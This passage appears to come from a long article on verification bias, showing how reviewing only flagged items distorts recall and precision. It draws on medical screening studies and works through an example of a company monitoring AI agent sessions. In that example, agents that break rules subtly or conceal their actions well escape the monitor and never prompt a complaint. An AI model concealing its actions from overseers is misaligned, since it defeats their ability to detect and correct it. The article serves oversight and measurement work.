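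The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, doctors are equally likely to examine the ill and the healthy. Statisticians call this "missing at random". It holds if a computer picks patients at random, but often fails if doctors pick the ones whose symptoms worry them. In the agent example, it would fail if staff opened low-scoring sessions after customer complaints, since those sessions would be worse than others with the same scores. Precision can be wrong for the same reason. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, precision is unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets the definitive examination, but not when other information about the patient also affects the choice.

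Alonzo applies the correction to a study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test for coronary artery disease, in 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Doctors confirmed or ruled out the disease in 50 of the 80 patients who tested positive and 28 of the 407 who tested negative. Recall is 74% when calculated from only these 78 patients and 24% after the correction.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the 28 examined patients, who stand in for all 407 with a negative result. Fifteen of the 28 had the disease, and the doctors may well have chosen the 28 because they seemed ill. If, among patients with a negative result, doctors were five times as likely to examine an ill patient as a healthy one, recall would be 47%. A later version of the method, published by Zhou in 1993, allows for such a ratio, but the researcher has to supply it and, as Alonzo points out, usually doesn't know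 it.

Instead of guessing how many of the unexamined patients are ill, researchers can calculate the rates for every possible number. This gives every pair of rates that the data allow, a set that Kosinski and Barnhart named the "test ignorance region". In the echocardiography study, recall could be anything from 10% to 83%.

The correction breaks down completely if nobody reviews any unflagged items. The formula then needs the share of positives among zero reviewed items, which is zero divided by zero. Suppose the company somehow reviewed all 10,000 flags and found all 850 bad sessions among them. Its estimate of recall would still depend entirely on what it assumed about the 990,000 unflagged sessions:

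| Assumed share of unflagged sessions that are bad | Missed bad sessions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.015% (the truth) | 150 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 46% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 8% |

More recent methods that weight each reviewed item by the inverse of its chance of review have the same weakness, because no weight can represent items that had no chance of being reviewed. An analyst can also use the reviewed items to fit a curve for how the share of positives changes with the score, then extend it to scores where no items were reviewed. The estimate for low scores then comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

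### ROC curves drawn from selected cases

A company might also use its reviewed items to draw an ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2017) analyzes the case where the detector being evaluated also selected the test cases.

At any threshold above the cut-off for review, leaving out the low-scoring items raises the detector's measured recall, because it removes positives that the detector missed. It also raises the measured false-positive rate, because it removes harmless items that the detector correctly ignored. Higher recall moves a point on the ROC curve up, which makes the detector look better, and a higher false-positive rate moves it to the right, which makes the detector look worse. Cook proves that, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the change in the false-positive rate has the larger effect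 and the whole curve drops. The curve no longer reflects the many harmless items that the detector ranked far below the positives.

Cook used ratings of white wines to show how checking only a model's top-ranked outputs can lower its measured performance. Experts had scored every wine. A model trained on two thirds of the wines predicted which of the rest were good, and the area under its ROC curve was 0.83. Cook then imagined that the experts had time to taste only the half that the model ranked highest. On that half, the same model's area was 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

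Selection would also lower the area in the agent example. If sessions in the same band are treated as tied, the area is 0.92 for the whole stream and 0.83 for the 10,000 flagged sessions.

The bias can go the other way if a different detector selected the cases. In one of Cook's simulations, the area under a strong classifier's curve rose from 0.83 to 0.94 when a second strong classifier, whose scores were unrelated to the first one's, had chosen the test data. With more closely related scores, the area usually fell. A company might compare its current detector with a possible replacement on past reviews. The current detector chose those reviews, so its curve is too low. The replacement's curve may be too high if it works very differently, so the company could easily switch to a worse detector.

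Cook also offers a correction, which assumes that the score and an item's underlying tendency to be positive jointly follow a normal distribution. It uses the reviewed items to estimate how strongly the two are related, then draws the curve that this implies for the whole stream. For the wines, the corrected area under the curve was 0.81, close to the true 0.83. The same calculation also estimates the base rate, and Cook suggests that a tax authority could use it to estimate how many returns contain errors.

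That result is encouraging, but the wines were an easy case because half of them were still in the data and, by Cook's estimate, about 70% were good. The company in the example reviews one session in 1,000 and is looking for something that occurs just as rarely. Almost all of its corrected curve would come from assuming a normal distribution, and its reviews could not test that assumption at low scores.

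### Comparing two detectors on the same stream

Although the company can't calculate the recall of any one detector from reviewed flags, it can find out which of two has the higher recall, and by what factor. It has to run both on the same sessions and review everything that either one flags. Suppose that detector A finds 600 bad sessions and wrongly flags 400 harmless ones, while detector B finds 660 and wrongly flags 800. Each detector's recall is the number it found divided by the total number of bad sessions, which nobody knows but which is the same for both. In the ratio of the two recalls, this total cancels:

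recall of B ÷ recall of A = (660 ÷ total bad) ÷ (600 ÷ total bad) = 660 ÷ 600 = 1.1

The total number of harmless sessions cancels in the same way, so B's false-positive rate is 800 ÷ 400 = 2 times A's. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) credits this result to Schatzkin and colleagues, who developed it for medical screening. It lets researchers compare two cancer tests without biopsying people who tested negative on both.

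Broemeling gives an invented example of 82 patients who have both a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer. Doctors biopsy only the 61 with at least one positive scan. CT finds 26 cancers with 13 false alarms, and MRI finds 23 with 17, so CT has 1.13 times the recall of MRI and about three quarters of its false-positive rate. Broemeling also compares two ways of combining the scans. Counting a patient as positive if either scan is positive finds 35 cancers, and requiring both to be positive finds 14, so the first rule has 2.5 times the recall of the second but 6.5 times the false-positive rate.

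These ratios don't show whether either detector works well. If the stream contained 6,600 bad sessions, detector B would find only a tenth of them but still have 1.1 times A's recall.

The overlap between the detectors puts a ceiling on each one's recall. Suppose 540 bad sessions set off both A and B. Together they found 600 + 660 − 540, or 720, different bad sessions, so A's recall is at most 600 ÷ 720, or 83%, and B's is at most 92%. Estimating the total number of bad sessions requires an assumption about how the misses are related. Assuming the misses are independent gives an estimate of 600 × 660 ÷ 540, or 733, while the true total in the example is 1,000. Detectors tend to miss the same subtle cases, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated recall too high.

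Detector B has higher recall but more false positives, so the company has to decide whether the extra detections are worth the extra false flags. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, suggest reporting the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive. Here that is 400 ÷ 60, or about seven extra false flags for each extra bad session found. Chock and colleagues point out that this ratio depends on the base rate. If bad sessions were ten times as common and each detector's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, B would raise less than one extra false flag for each extra bad session found.

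A company can also use past reviews to evaluate a second filter that it applies only to items the first detector has flagged. This requires no new reviews, since the filter can only remove flags. Suppose a filter keeps 570 of the 600 bad sessions and 100 of the 400 harmless ones. The combination then has 95% of the first detector's recall and 25% of its false-positive rate. *Methods for Assessing Improvement in Specificity* (2009) extends this to filters that give a score. Its "relative ROC curve" plots these two percentages against each other as the filter's threshold changes.

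The comparison is less reliable when the two detectors see different items. Many medical trials give one test to half the participants and the other test to the rest, and the unknown totals cancel only if the disease is equally common in both halves. Random assignment should ensure this, but people can drop out. Van de Ven and colleagues discuss a trial of cervical cancer screening in which some women took their own samples and others had a professional take them. More women withdrew from the second group, and those who withdrew may have been at higher risk because they had also missed earlier screening. Their remedy is to give everyone who tests positive the other test as well. A company that runs one detector in March and its replacement in April has a similar problem, since bad sessions may be more common in one of the months. Running both detectors on the same sessions avoids this problem.

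### How trends mislead

Operators often track precision each month to see whether a detector is getting better or worse. If staff always review the same number of items, precision can change a lot just because traffic changes.

Suppose the company's traffic doubles to 2,000,000 sessions, with the same detector and the same share of bad sessions. Staff still review the 1,000 highest scores, but these are now the top 0.05% of sessions instead of the top 0.1%, so the cut-off is higher. If 375 of the 600 bad sessions in the original high band were among its top 500, the top 1,000 sessions now contain 750 bad ones. If traffic instead halves, staff finish the high band after 500 reviews and do the other 500 in the middle band, where they find, say, another 50 bad sessions.

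| Sessions scanned | Bad sessions | Found in 1,000 reviews | Measured precision | Share of bad sessions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500 | 350 | 35% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 60% |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 750 | 75% | 38% |

As traffic grew, staff found a smaller share of the bad sessions, but a manager who looked only at precision would think the detector had improved greatly. The base rate is the same in every row, yet the number of bad sessions found per million scanned falls from 700 to 375, which could look as if the agents were behaving better.

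Researchers who study search engines noticed the same effect in the 1990s. Precision at k, the share of relevant documents among the first k results, rose when they searched a whole collection instead of a sample of it. Cormack, Lhotak and Palmer explain in *Estimating Precision by Random Sampling* that a search engine returns the documents it scores as most likely to be relevant, and a larger collection contains more documents with very high scores. Fraud teams face the same situation when they can investigate only a limited number of cases. According to *The fraud loss for selecting the model complexity in fraud detection* (2021), picking the best cases to investigate is then equivalent to maximising precision at k.

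*On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections* shows mathematically that precision at k levels off as volume grows for some distributions of scores. This would happen, for example, if a detector gave its maximum score to many sessions and 60% of those were bad. Once more than 1,000 sessions had that score, staff would be choosing among ties, and precision would stay at about 60% however much traffic grew.

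The company can remove most of the distortion by calculating precision above the same score in every period. In the table, precision above the busiest period's cut-off is 75% in all three rows. This precision still depends on the base rate. If bad sessions became twice as common, it would rise from 75% to about 86% with no change in the detector.

### Tuning and retraining on reviewed flags

Most operators also use review results to adjust the detector. Reviewers see its false alarms every day but rarely see the cases it misses, so the adjustments tend to make it flag less.

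*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined exclusions in Sigma, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst can add an exclusion, such as a program name that the rule will then ignore. Over nine years, analysts added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. Exclusions lasted just as long when their rule was the only one in the collection for a particular attack technique.

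Each exclusion was probably sensible when the analyst added it, but how dangerous it is depends on how easily an attacker can match it. In Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study, 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location would cover any program whose author chose the right filename. The study doesn't measure how many attacks got through as a result, and a company that reviewed only its alerts couldn't measure it either. It would see false alarms fall and precision rise whether or not the exclusions also let attacks through.

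Retraining a statistical detector can have a similar effect. Of the 150 bad sessions that the company's detector misses, 115 involve subtle rule-breaking. These sessions get low scores, so nobody reviews them. If the company trains its next detector only on reviewed sessions, it will have few examples of subtle rule-breaking to learn from. If the company also includes the unreviewed sessions and labels them harmless, some subtle rule-breaking will be mislabeled, and the new detector may give such sessions even lower scores. Staff will then review the new detector's highest-scoring sessions and again won't see what it misses.

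Machine-learning researchers call this problem "selective labels", and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that it is closely related to verification bias in medicine. It is well known in payment fraud, where banks can quickly label only a small number of transactions, usually the riskiest. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) warns that the resulting training data are not representative.

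Collecting more labels of the same kind may not help. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied insurers that investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and update their model with the results. They prove that the usual updating formula remains valid even though the insurer chose which claims to investigate, provided it used only past data to choose them. However, an insurer that keeps investigating claims with similar characteristics learns how common fraud is among those claims but little about how fraud depends on other characteristics. In their simulations, the model could converge to wrong values however many claims the insurer investigated.

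Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims to investigate at random instead, with a probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. Likely frauds are still the most likely to be investigated, but every claim has some chance. In the simulations, a model updated this way learned the correct values. The evidence is limited because the general conditions under which the method works are a conjecture, and the simulations assume that the model has the right mathematical form, which a real insurer can't be sure of.

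Random selection also finds fewer bad items in the short run. If the agent company drew its 1,000 reviews this way, and its scores were accurate probabilities that varied little within each band, about 600 reviews would fall in the high band, 250 in the middle and 150 in the low. Staff would find about 367 bad sessions instead of 600. They would get their first direct evidence about the middle band, where about seven of the 250 reviewed sessions would be bad. They would almost certainly find no bad sessions among the 150 from the low band.

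## Studies that learned the truth about the unreviewed cases

Verification bias is easiest to measure when someone later checks the cases that would normally go unchecked. In a few medical studies, doctors examined many patients who had tested negative, and the results show how large the bias can be.

### The prostate blood test

The PSA test measures a protein that the prostate gland makes, and doctors offered a biopsy mainly after a reading above 4 ng/ml. Hoffman, Gilliland and colleagues (2002), in *Prostate-specific antigen testing accuracy in community practice*, studied its routine use in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Of 41,261 men who took the test, 2,620 had a biopsy within a year, and 930 of those had cancer. Among the men with biopsies, the test's recall was 86% and its false-positive rate was 67%. Hoffman and colleagues warned that these figures were probably biased, because men with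 readings of 4 or more were 15 times as likely to have a biopsy as men with lower readings.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial gave a much better measurement, although its purpose was to test the drug finasteride. Researchers enrolled 18,882 American men aged 55 or over and gave about half of them the drug and the rest a placebo. At the start, every man had a PSA reading of 3.0 or less and a normal physical examination of the prostate. Doctors repeated both tests every year for seven years and recommended a biopsy if the reading rose above 4.0 or the examination was abnormal. At the end, they recommended a biopsy to all the men not yet diagnosed with cancer, whatever their PSA.

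In the placebo group, 2,950 men had normal results throughout and then had the final biopsy, which few of them would have had in ordinary practice. Doctors found cancer in 449 of these men, or 15.2%. The share rose with the reading, from 6.6% of men with readings of 0.5 or lower to 26.9% of men with readings between 3.1 and 4.0, so no reading was low enough to rule out cancer.

Ankerst, Chi and colleagues (2005), in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, calculated the test's error rates from all 5,587 men in the placebo group who had at least one biopsy. At a cut-off of 4.1, recall was 20.5%, about a quarter of the Albuquerque figure, and the false-positive rate was 6.2%, less than a tenth of Albuquerque's.

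The two studies involved different men, but selective biopsy can explain most of the gap. In Albuquerque, about 800 of the 930 cancers were in men with high readings and 130 were in men with low ones. Men with low readings were one fifteenth as likely to have a biopsy as men with high readings, so the Begg and Greenes correction multiplies the 130 by 15 to get 1,950. Recall then falls to 800 ÷ 2,750, or 29%, and the same scaling lowers the false-positive rate to 12%. Both figures are close to the trial's results.

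The area under the ROC curve was almost the same in both studies, at 0.67 and 0.68. Selective biopsy had raised recall and the false-positive rate together, which mostly moves a point along the curve. Comparing only the areas would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The trial's recall of 20.5% may be too low for men in general. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* (Jen, Chang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the trial had turned away men with high readings at the start, whose cancers the test would have caught most easily. On the other hand, a biopsy takes only a few small samples and can miss a tumour. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which a 12-sample biopsy found only 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, but about 80% of the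 clinically significant ones.

Doctors also disagreed about how much the missed cancers mattered. Only 67 of the 449 were high-grade, meaning that the cells looked abnormal enough to suggest a more aggressive tumour. Zepf's *Tips from Other Journals* reports a commentator's view that a 15% cancer rate was unsurprising, since autopsies often find prostate cancer in men who died of something else. In Rotterdam, researchers followed 15,582 men with readings below 3 who did not have a biopsy. Over 12 years, these men were one twentieth as likely to die of prostate cancer as men with higher readings, according to MDedge's *Biopsy Is Discouraged in Men With PSA Less Than 3 ng/mL*. The test therefore misses most prostate cancers but probably a much smaller share of the deadly ones. In the trial, the area under the test's ROC curve was 0.68 for any cancer and 0.83 when Ankerst and colleagues counted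 only the highest grades as positive.

### Why a few missed cases decide the estimate

The trial biopsied thousands of men with low readings. Most studies have very few such biopsies and rely on a statistical correction. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008), Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected figures can be unreliable.

They start with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to be ill. It is normal for the other 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy. Each of those 40 stands for ten patients in the corrected estimate, so each ill patient among them adds ten missed cases:

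| Ill patients among the 40 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected recall | 100% | 87% | 77% | 69% | 63% | 57% |

One patient can change recall by 13 percentage points. If researchers repeated the study, they could easily find two ill patients instead of five by chance alone.

For a larger experiment, Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 people, a tenth of them ill, and a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.750. They then hid about 90% of the diagnoses. They kept 34% in the top tenth of test results but only 0.6% in the bottom tenth, much as a screening programme would. In the lower half of the results, 99 of the 2,500 people were ill, but the researchers could see the diagnoses of only about 2% of the 2,500. They hid and corrected the same data five times:

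| Known diagnoses in the lower half | Ill people among them | Corrected area |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.690 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.852 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.550 |
| 61 | 0 | 0.812 |
| 65 | 3 | 0.790 |

An area of 0.550 would mean that the test was barely better than guessing, while 0.852 would make it look quite good. The number of missed cases doesn't fully explain the differences, since two runs with two missed cases each gave very different areas. Where those cases fall probably matters too. In the bottom tenth, the researchers could see about three diagnoses out of 500. If one of those three people was ill, the correction would estimate 167 ill people in that tenth, equal to a third of all the ill people in the simulation.

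The corrected area averaged 0.758 over 2,000 repetitions, which was nearly right. But the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when every diagnosis was known. Cronin and Vickers calculate that the study of 5,000 people was about as precise as a study of 100 people with complete diagnoses. The 95% confidence intervals were also too narrow, containing the true area only 77% of the time. Cronin and Vickers had calculated them by repeatedly resampling the known cases, which cannot produce any missed cases if the known cases include none.

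Extra checks helped only if they found missed cases. In one version, the researchers kept 60% of the diagnoses (about 3,000), almost all from the upper 60% of test results, and the estimates ranged from 0.552 to 0.819. In another, they kept only 10% (about 500) but spread them fairly evenly across the test results, and the estimates were better, ranging from 0.677 to 0.820.

In published studies, too, a single missed case can substantially change the estimated accuracy. One study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100%, but doctors had found no missed cases, and finding one would have lowered recall to 70%. Another study estimated the area under the ROC curve for the PSA test at 0.86 in men under 60. Cronin and Vickers estimated that one cancer among the roughly 2,300 men with the lowest readings would have reduced it to 0.78, and data from the prevention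 trial suggest that group had well over 100 cancers.

The correction is much steadier when doctors have found more missed cases. In a study of a heart scan given to 14,273 patients, doctors found 32 missed cases. Pavlou and colleagues report that the correction lowered recall from 98% to 65% and the false-positive rate from 87% to 33%. The corrected recall would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40.

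The agent company's estimate would be very unstable. Suppose it reviewed all 10,000 flags, plus 990 unflagged sessions picked at random. It would most likely find no bad sessions among the 990 and estimate recall at 100%. If it found one, that session would represent 1,000, and the estimate would drop to 46%. No possible result would give the true figure of 85%.

### Three screening tests on the same men

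Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening*, compared several corrections on real data from IP1-PROSTAGRAM, a prostate cancer screening study. They analysed 403 men who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA test with a cut-off of 3. Doctors recommended a biopsy if any of the three was positive, and 166 men had one. Of those, 16 had clinically significant cancer.

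Using three tests revealed many of the cancers that the PSA test missed. The PSA test flagged only six of the 16 men with cancer, and the other ten had a biopsy because of a scan. But 220 men were negative on all three tests and had no biopsy. Only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, because a computer program had spotted something suspicious on his MRI scan, and he didn't have significant cancer.

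Day and colleagues first calculated the rates from the biopsied men alone. They then applied the Begg and Greenes formula separately to each combination of test results. Their third method was multiple imputation. They used data from the biopsied men to predict the chance of cancer from the three test results, filled in each missing diagnosis at random according to that chance, and averaged the rates over 100 repetitions. The fourth method added Firth's correction, which reduces the errors in such predictions when there are few positive cases.

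| Method | MRI: recall | MRI: false-positive rate | Ultrasound: recall | Ultrasound: false-positive rate | PSA: recall | PSA: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsied men only | 87.5% | 49.3% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 37.5% | 19.3% |
| Begg and Greenes | 87.9% | 21.1% | 56.3% | 22.0% | 36.4% | 8.4% |
| Multiple imputation | 82.2% | 21.2% | 53.7% | 22.1% | 35.6% | 8.5% |
| Imputation with Firth's correction | 87.5% | 21.4% | 56.3% | 22.2% | 37.5% | 8.5% |

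All three corrections more than halved the false-positive rates. Those results are believable because most of the 220 men were surely free of significant cancer, and a few exceptions would hardly change the rates.

Recall barely changed, but this is weak evidence that the original figures were right. The corrections added at most three cancers to the 16, and they all relied on the same one man to represent the 220. If he had had cancer, the Begg and Greenes formula would have assigned cancer to all 220, and the estimated recall of MRI would have been about 7%.

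The prevention trial gives a rough idea of how many of the 220 men might have had cancer. In that trial, 2.3% of the men whose results were normal throughout had high-grade cancer. If the same share of the 220 men had it, that would be five men, and the recall of MRI would fall to about 69%. The real number of cancers is probably smaller, since the 220 men also had two clear scans.

### How often published studies have the bias

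*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two reviews besides those mentioned in the opening section. One found unrecognised verification bias in at least a third of 54 studies of tests for children, and the other found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. Hoffman and colleagues thought that almost all published studies of the PSA test, including their own, were open to this bias.

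Researchers seem to have become more careful over time. Cronin and Vickers describe a review, apparently one of those in the opening section, which found that 29% of studies from 1978 to 1981 had corrected for the bias, compared with 62% of those from 1990 to 1993. However, the cervical swab study shows that a study can make the correction and still report an unreliable recall.

Other reviews have tried to measure how much the bias changes a test's apparent accuracy. Pavlou and colleagues summarise two that used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive test among ill people divided by the odds among healthy people. Studies that left some patients unexamined had about the same ratio as other studies. Their error rates could still be wrong, because the ratio can stay the same when recall and the false-positive rate rise together.

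Studies that used a different, usually weaker check for people with negative tests had higher ratios, by a factor of 1.6 in one review and 2.2 in the other, though the 1.6 could be due to chance. With a weaker check, some of the ill people whom the test missed are counted as healthy, so recall looks too high.

### Waiting for missed cases to appear

The easiest weaker check is to follow everyone who tested negative and see who becomes ill. This spares them an invasive procedure, but it can miss cases. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of scans for blood clots in the lung in which 131 patients had a normal or nearly normal scan. About 9% of the 57 who had the definitive examination had a clot. The other 74 showed no sign of a clot for a year, and counting them as healthy lowered the figure to 4%.

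Breast screening programmes routinely use follow-up to look for missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. Half of the women, chosen at random, had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last screening. The detection rates in the first row below come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

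| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It measures the radiologists and the AI system working together rather than the AI system alone. The gain in recall was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial ruled out a rise of 20% or more, which was its main aim.

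Most of the gain in recall came from the extra cancers found at screening. Even with as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would have had a recall of 78%.

Comparing the two groups also suggests that follow-up missed some cancers. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but the total known by the end was 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without. Most likely, about one more woman per 1,000 in the standard group had a cancer that neither screening nor follow-up found. Counting those cancers would lower the standard group's recall from 74% to about 63%, and the AI group presumably had undetected cancers too.

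Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks a benefit is more likely, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Follow-up is much less reliable for slow-growing diseases. In a Finnish trial of PSA screening, Jen and colleagues looked at 18,954 men with readings below 4. Over four years, doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in 62 of them, or 0.3%. In the prevention trial, biopsies of men with similar readings found it in 15%.

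Prostate cancer can be detectable for years before it causes symptoms, 6.75 years on average according to an earlier analysis of the Finnish trial. Jen and colleagues used that figure to estimate how many men still had a hidden cancer when the four years ended. Here are their results for a cut-off of 4, beside those of the two American studies:

| How researchers learned who had cancer | Recall | False-positive rate |
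|---|---|---|
| Biopsies mostly after high readings (Hoffman and colleagues) | 86% | 67% |
| Four years of follow-up (Jen and colleagues) | 86% | 5.6% |
| Follow-up plus estimated hidden cancers (Jen and colleagues) | 55% | 5.7% |
| Biopsies at all readings (Ankerst and colleagues) | 20.5% | 6.2% |

Follow-up gave a false-positive rate close to the prevention trial's, but a recall as high as the uncorrected figure from Albuquerque. The recall estimate that accounts for hidden cancers is still far above 20.5%, partly because the model assumes that hidden cancers go on to cause symptoms, while biopsies also find cancers that never would.

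Follow-up can also make recall look too low, because some cancers start after the screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* looked back at Norwegian mammograms and found that about 45% of interval cancers had received the AI model's highest score at screening. Many of the others may have been invisible or absent at the time, and counting those as misses would understate the detector's recall.

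The length of follow-up therefore affects the result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from the UK, with 39 months of follow-up. Recall was 54.1% for the AI system and 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, both far below the Swedish figures. A longer follow-up gives more cancers time to appear and count as misses, though the studies also differ in other ways, such as counting one reader instead of two. The comparison between the AI system and the radiologist is safer, because both were judged against the same later diagnoses.

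Follow-up is also harder to interpret when flags lead to action. If a hospital treats a patient after an alert and the patient stays well, follow-up can't show whether the alert was false or the treatment worked, unless the hospital withholds alerts for some randomly chosen patients.

The agent company could use customer complaints as its follow-up. Staff found 600 of the 1,000 bad sessions and never looked at the other 400. If complaints revealed 100 of those within a year, the company would estimate its reviews' recall as 600 ÷ 700, or 86%, when the true recall was 60%. Waiting longer would help only if customers eventually noticed the remaining 300, and an agent that had concealed its actions well might never cause a complaint.

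## Random checks of outputs that would not otherwise be reviewed

The agent company can draw sessions at random, including ones with low scores, and have its staff read them instead of waiting for complaints. A random audit samples the live stream, which a test set only imitates, and it includes sessions that staff would otherwise never open. The drawback is that it takes a lot of staff time, because nearly all of those sessions are harmless and staff must read many to find a harmful one.

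### Weighting by the inverse of the chance of review

An audit doesn't have to give every session the same chance of review. The company only has to know each session's chance and make sure that none is zero. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, describes the standard correction for unequal chances, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If staff had a chance π of drawing a session, that session counts 1/π times:

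estimated number of bad sessions = sum of 1/π over the bad sessions found

A bad session with a 1 in 30 chance of review appears, on average, in one audit out of 30, and it counts 30 times when it does. Its average count per audit is therefore one, as it should be. The same weighting works for harmless sessions and false flags, so the company can calculate every error rate from weighted counts.

The Begg and Greenes correction weights reviewed items in the same way, but its "missing at random" assumption often fails when doctors choose whom to examine. In a random audit, a computer picks the sessions, so the assumption holds by design.

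If the company exempts certain customers for privacy reasons, or if its monitor never records some sessions, the results of a random audit apply only to the remaining sessions. Reviewers can cause the same problem by skipping a session because its log is long or confusing and opening another instead. Confusing sessions then have a lower chance of review than the company thinks, and they may well be worse than average.

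### Simple and stratified samples

Suppose the staff can read another 3,300 sessions, which takes 550 hours at ten minutes each. In a simple random sample, every session has the same chance of being picked, so flagged and bad sessions should appear at about the same rates as in the full stream. The sample would contain about 33 flagged sessions and three bad ones.

If the detector flags all three bad sessions in the sample and 30 of the 3,297 good ones, the estimated false-positive rate is 30 ÷ 3,297, or 0.91%. Its 95% confidence interval, from 0.61% to 1.30%, is narrow enough to be useful. Estimated precision is 3 ÷ 33, or 9%, but the interval runs from 2% to 24%. Estimated recall is 100%, but the interval starts at 29% because the estimate depends on only three bad sessions.

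Stratified sampling makes better use of the same hours. The company divides the stream into groups, called strata, draws a separate random sample from each, and adds up the results:

estimated number of bad sessions = sum over strata of (sessions in the stratum × share bad among those reviewed)

The three score bands can serve as strata. Staff have already read the whole high band, so they read 300 sessions from the middle band and 3,000 from the low band. A typical result would be eight bad sessions in the middle band and none in the low band.

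| Band | Sessions | Reviewed | Weight | Bad found | Estimated bad | True bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 300 | 30 | 8 | 240 | 250 |
| Low | 990,000 | 3,000 | 330 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

Staff have now read 4,300 sessions and found 608 bad ones, which is 14%. The true base rate is 0.1%, so an estimate made without the weights would be far too high.

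The audit gives an estimate of 8,760 false flags in the middle band. Adding the 400 from the high band gives 9,160, for a false-positive rate of 0.92%, which is correct. Allowing for chance in the 300 reviews, the rate is between 0.89% and 0.93%. Precision is 8.4%, with an interval from 7.0% to 10.7%. Before the audit, the company knew only that precision was between 6% and 60%. The 300 reviews took 50 hours.

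Measuring the false-positive rate takes few checks because almost every flag in the middle band is false. If 5% of those flags are right instead of 1%, the band contains five times as many bad sessions but only about 4% fewer false flags.

Dividing the reviews 300 to 3,000 is also close to the best choice for estimating the total number of bad sessions. The usual rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of reviews in each band proportional to N × √(p × (1 − p)), where N is the number of sessions in the band and p is the share that are bad. For these two bands, it gives 357 and 2,943 reviews. The company couldn't have calculated this split beforehand, because the audit is meant to measure p, but a rough guess at p or a small pilot audit would have brought it close.

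### What finding no bad sessions shows

Staff spent 500 hours reviewing 3,000 sessions from the low band and found no bad ones. The band has 150 bad sessions among 990,000, so a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 63% of the time. Finding none gives an estimated recall of 100%. If staff had found one, it would have counted as 330 bad sessions, and the estimated recall would have been 72%.

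A result of zero still puts a limit on the share of bad sessions. If the share is p, the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

largest plausible share = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

With n = 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%, or 990 missed sessions. The company estimates that the detector caught 840, so recall could be as low as 840 ÷ (840 + 990), or 46%. A strict 95% lower bound on recall would be about 37%, because the estimate of 840 could be too high.

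Reading more sessions helps slowly:

| Low-band reviews, none bad | Staff hours | Most missed sessions | Lowest recall | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 500 | 988 | 46% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 297 | 74% | 22% |
| 20,000 | 3,333 | 148 | 85% | 5% |

As the last column shows, a larger audit is more likely to find some of the 150 missed sessions, and the limits in the table apply only if it finds none. To find ten of them on average, staff would have to read 66,000 low-scoring sessions, which takes 11,000 hours. Even then, the interval for recall would run from about 75% to 92%.

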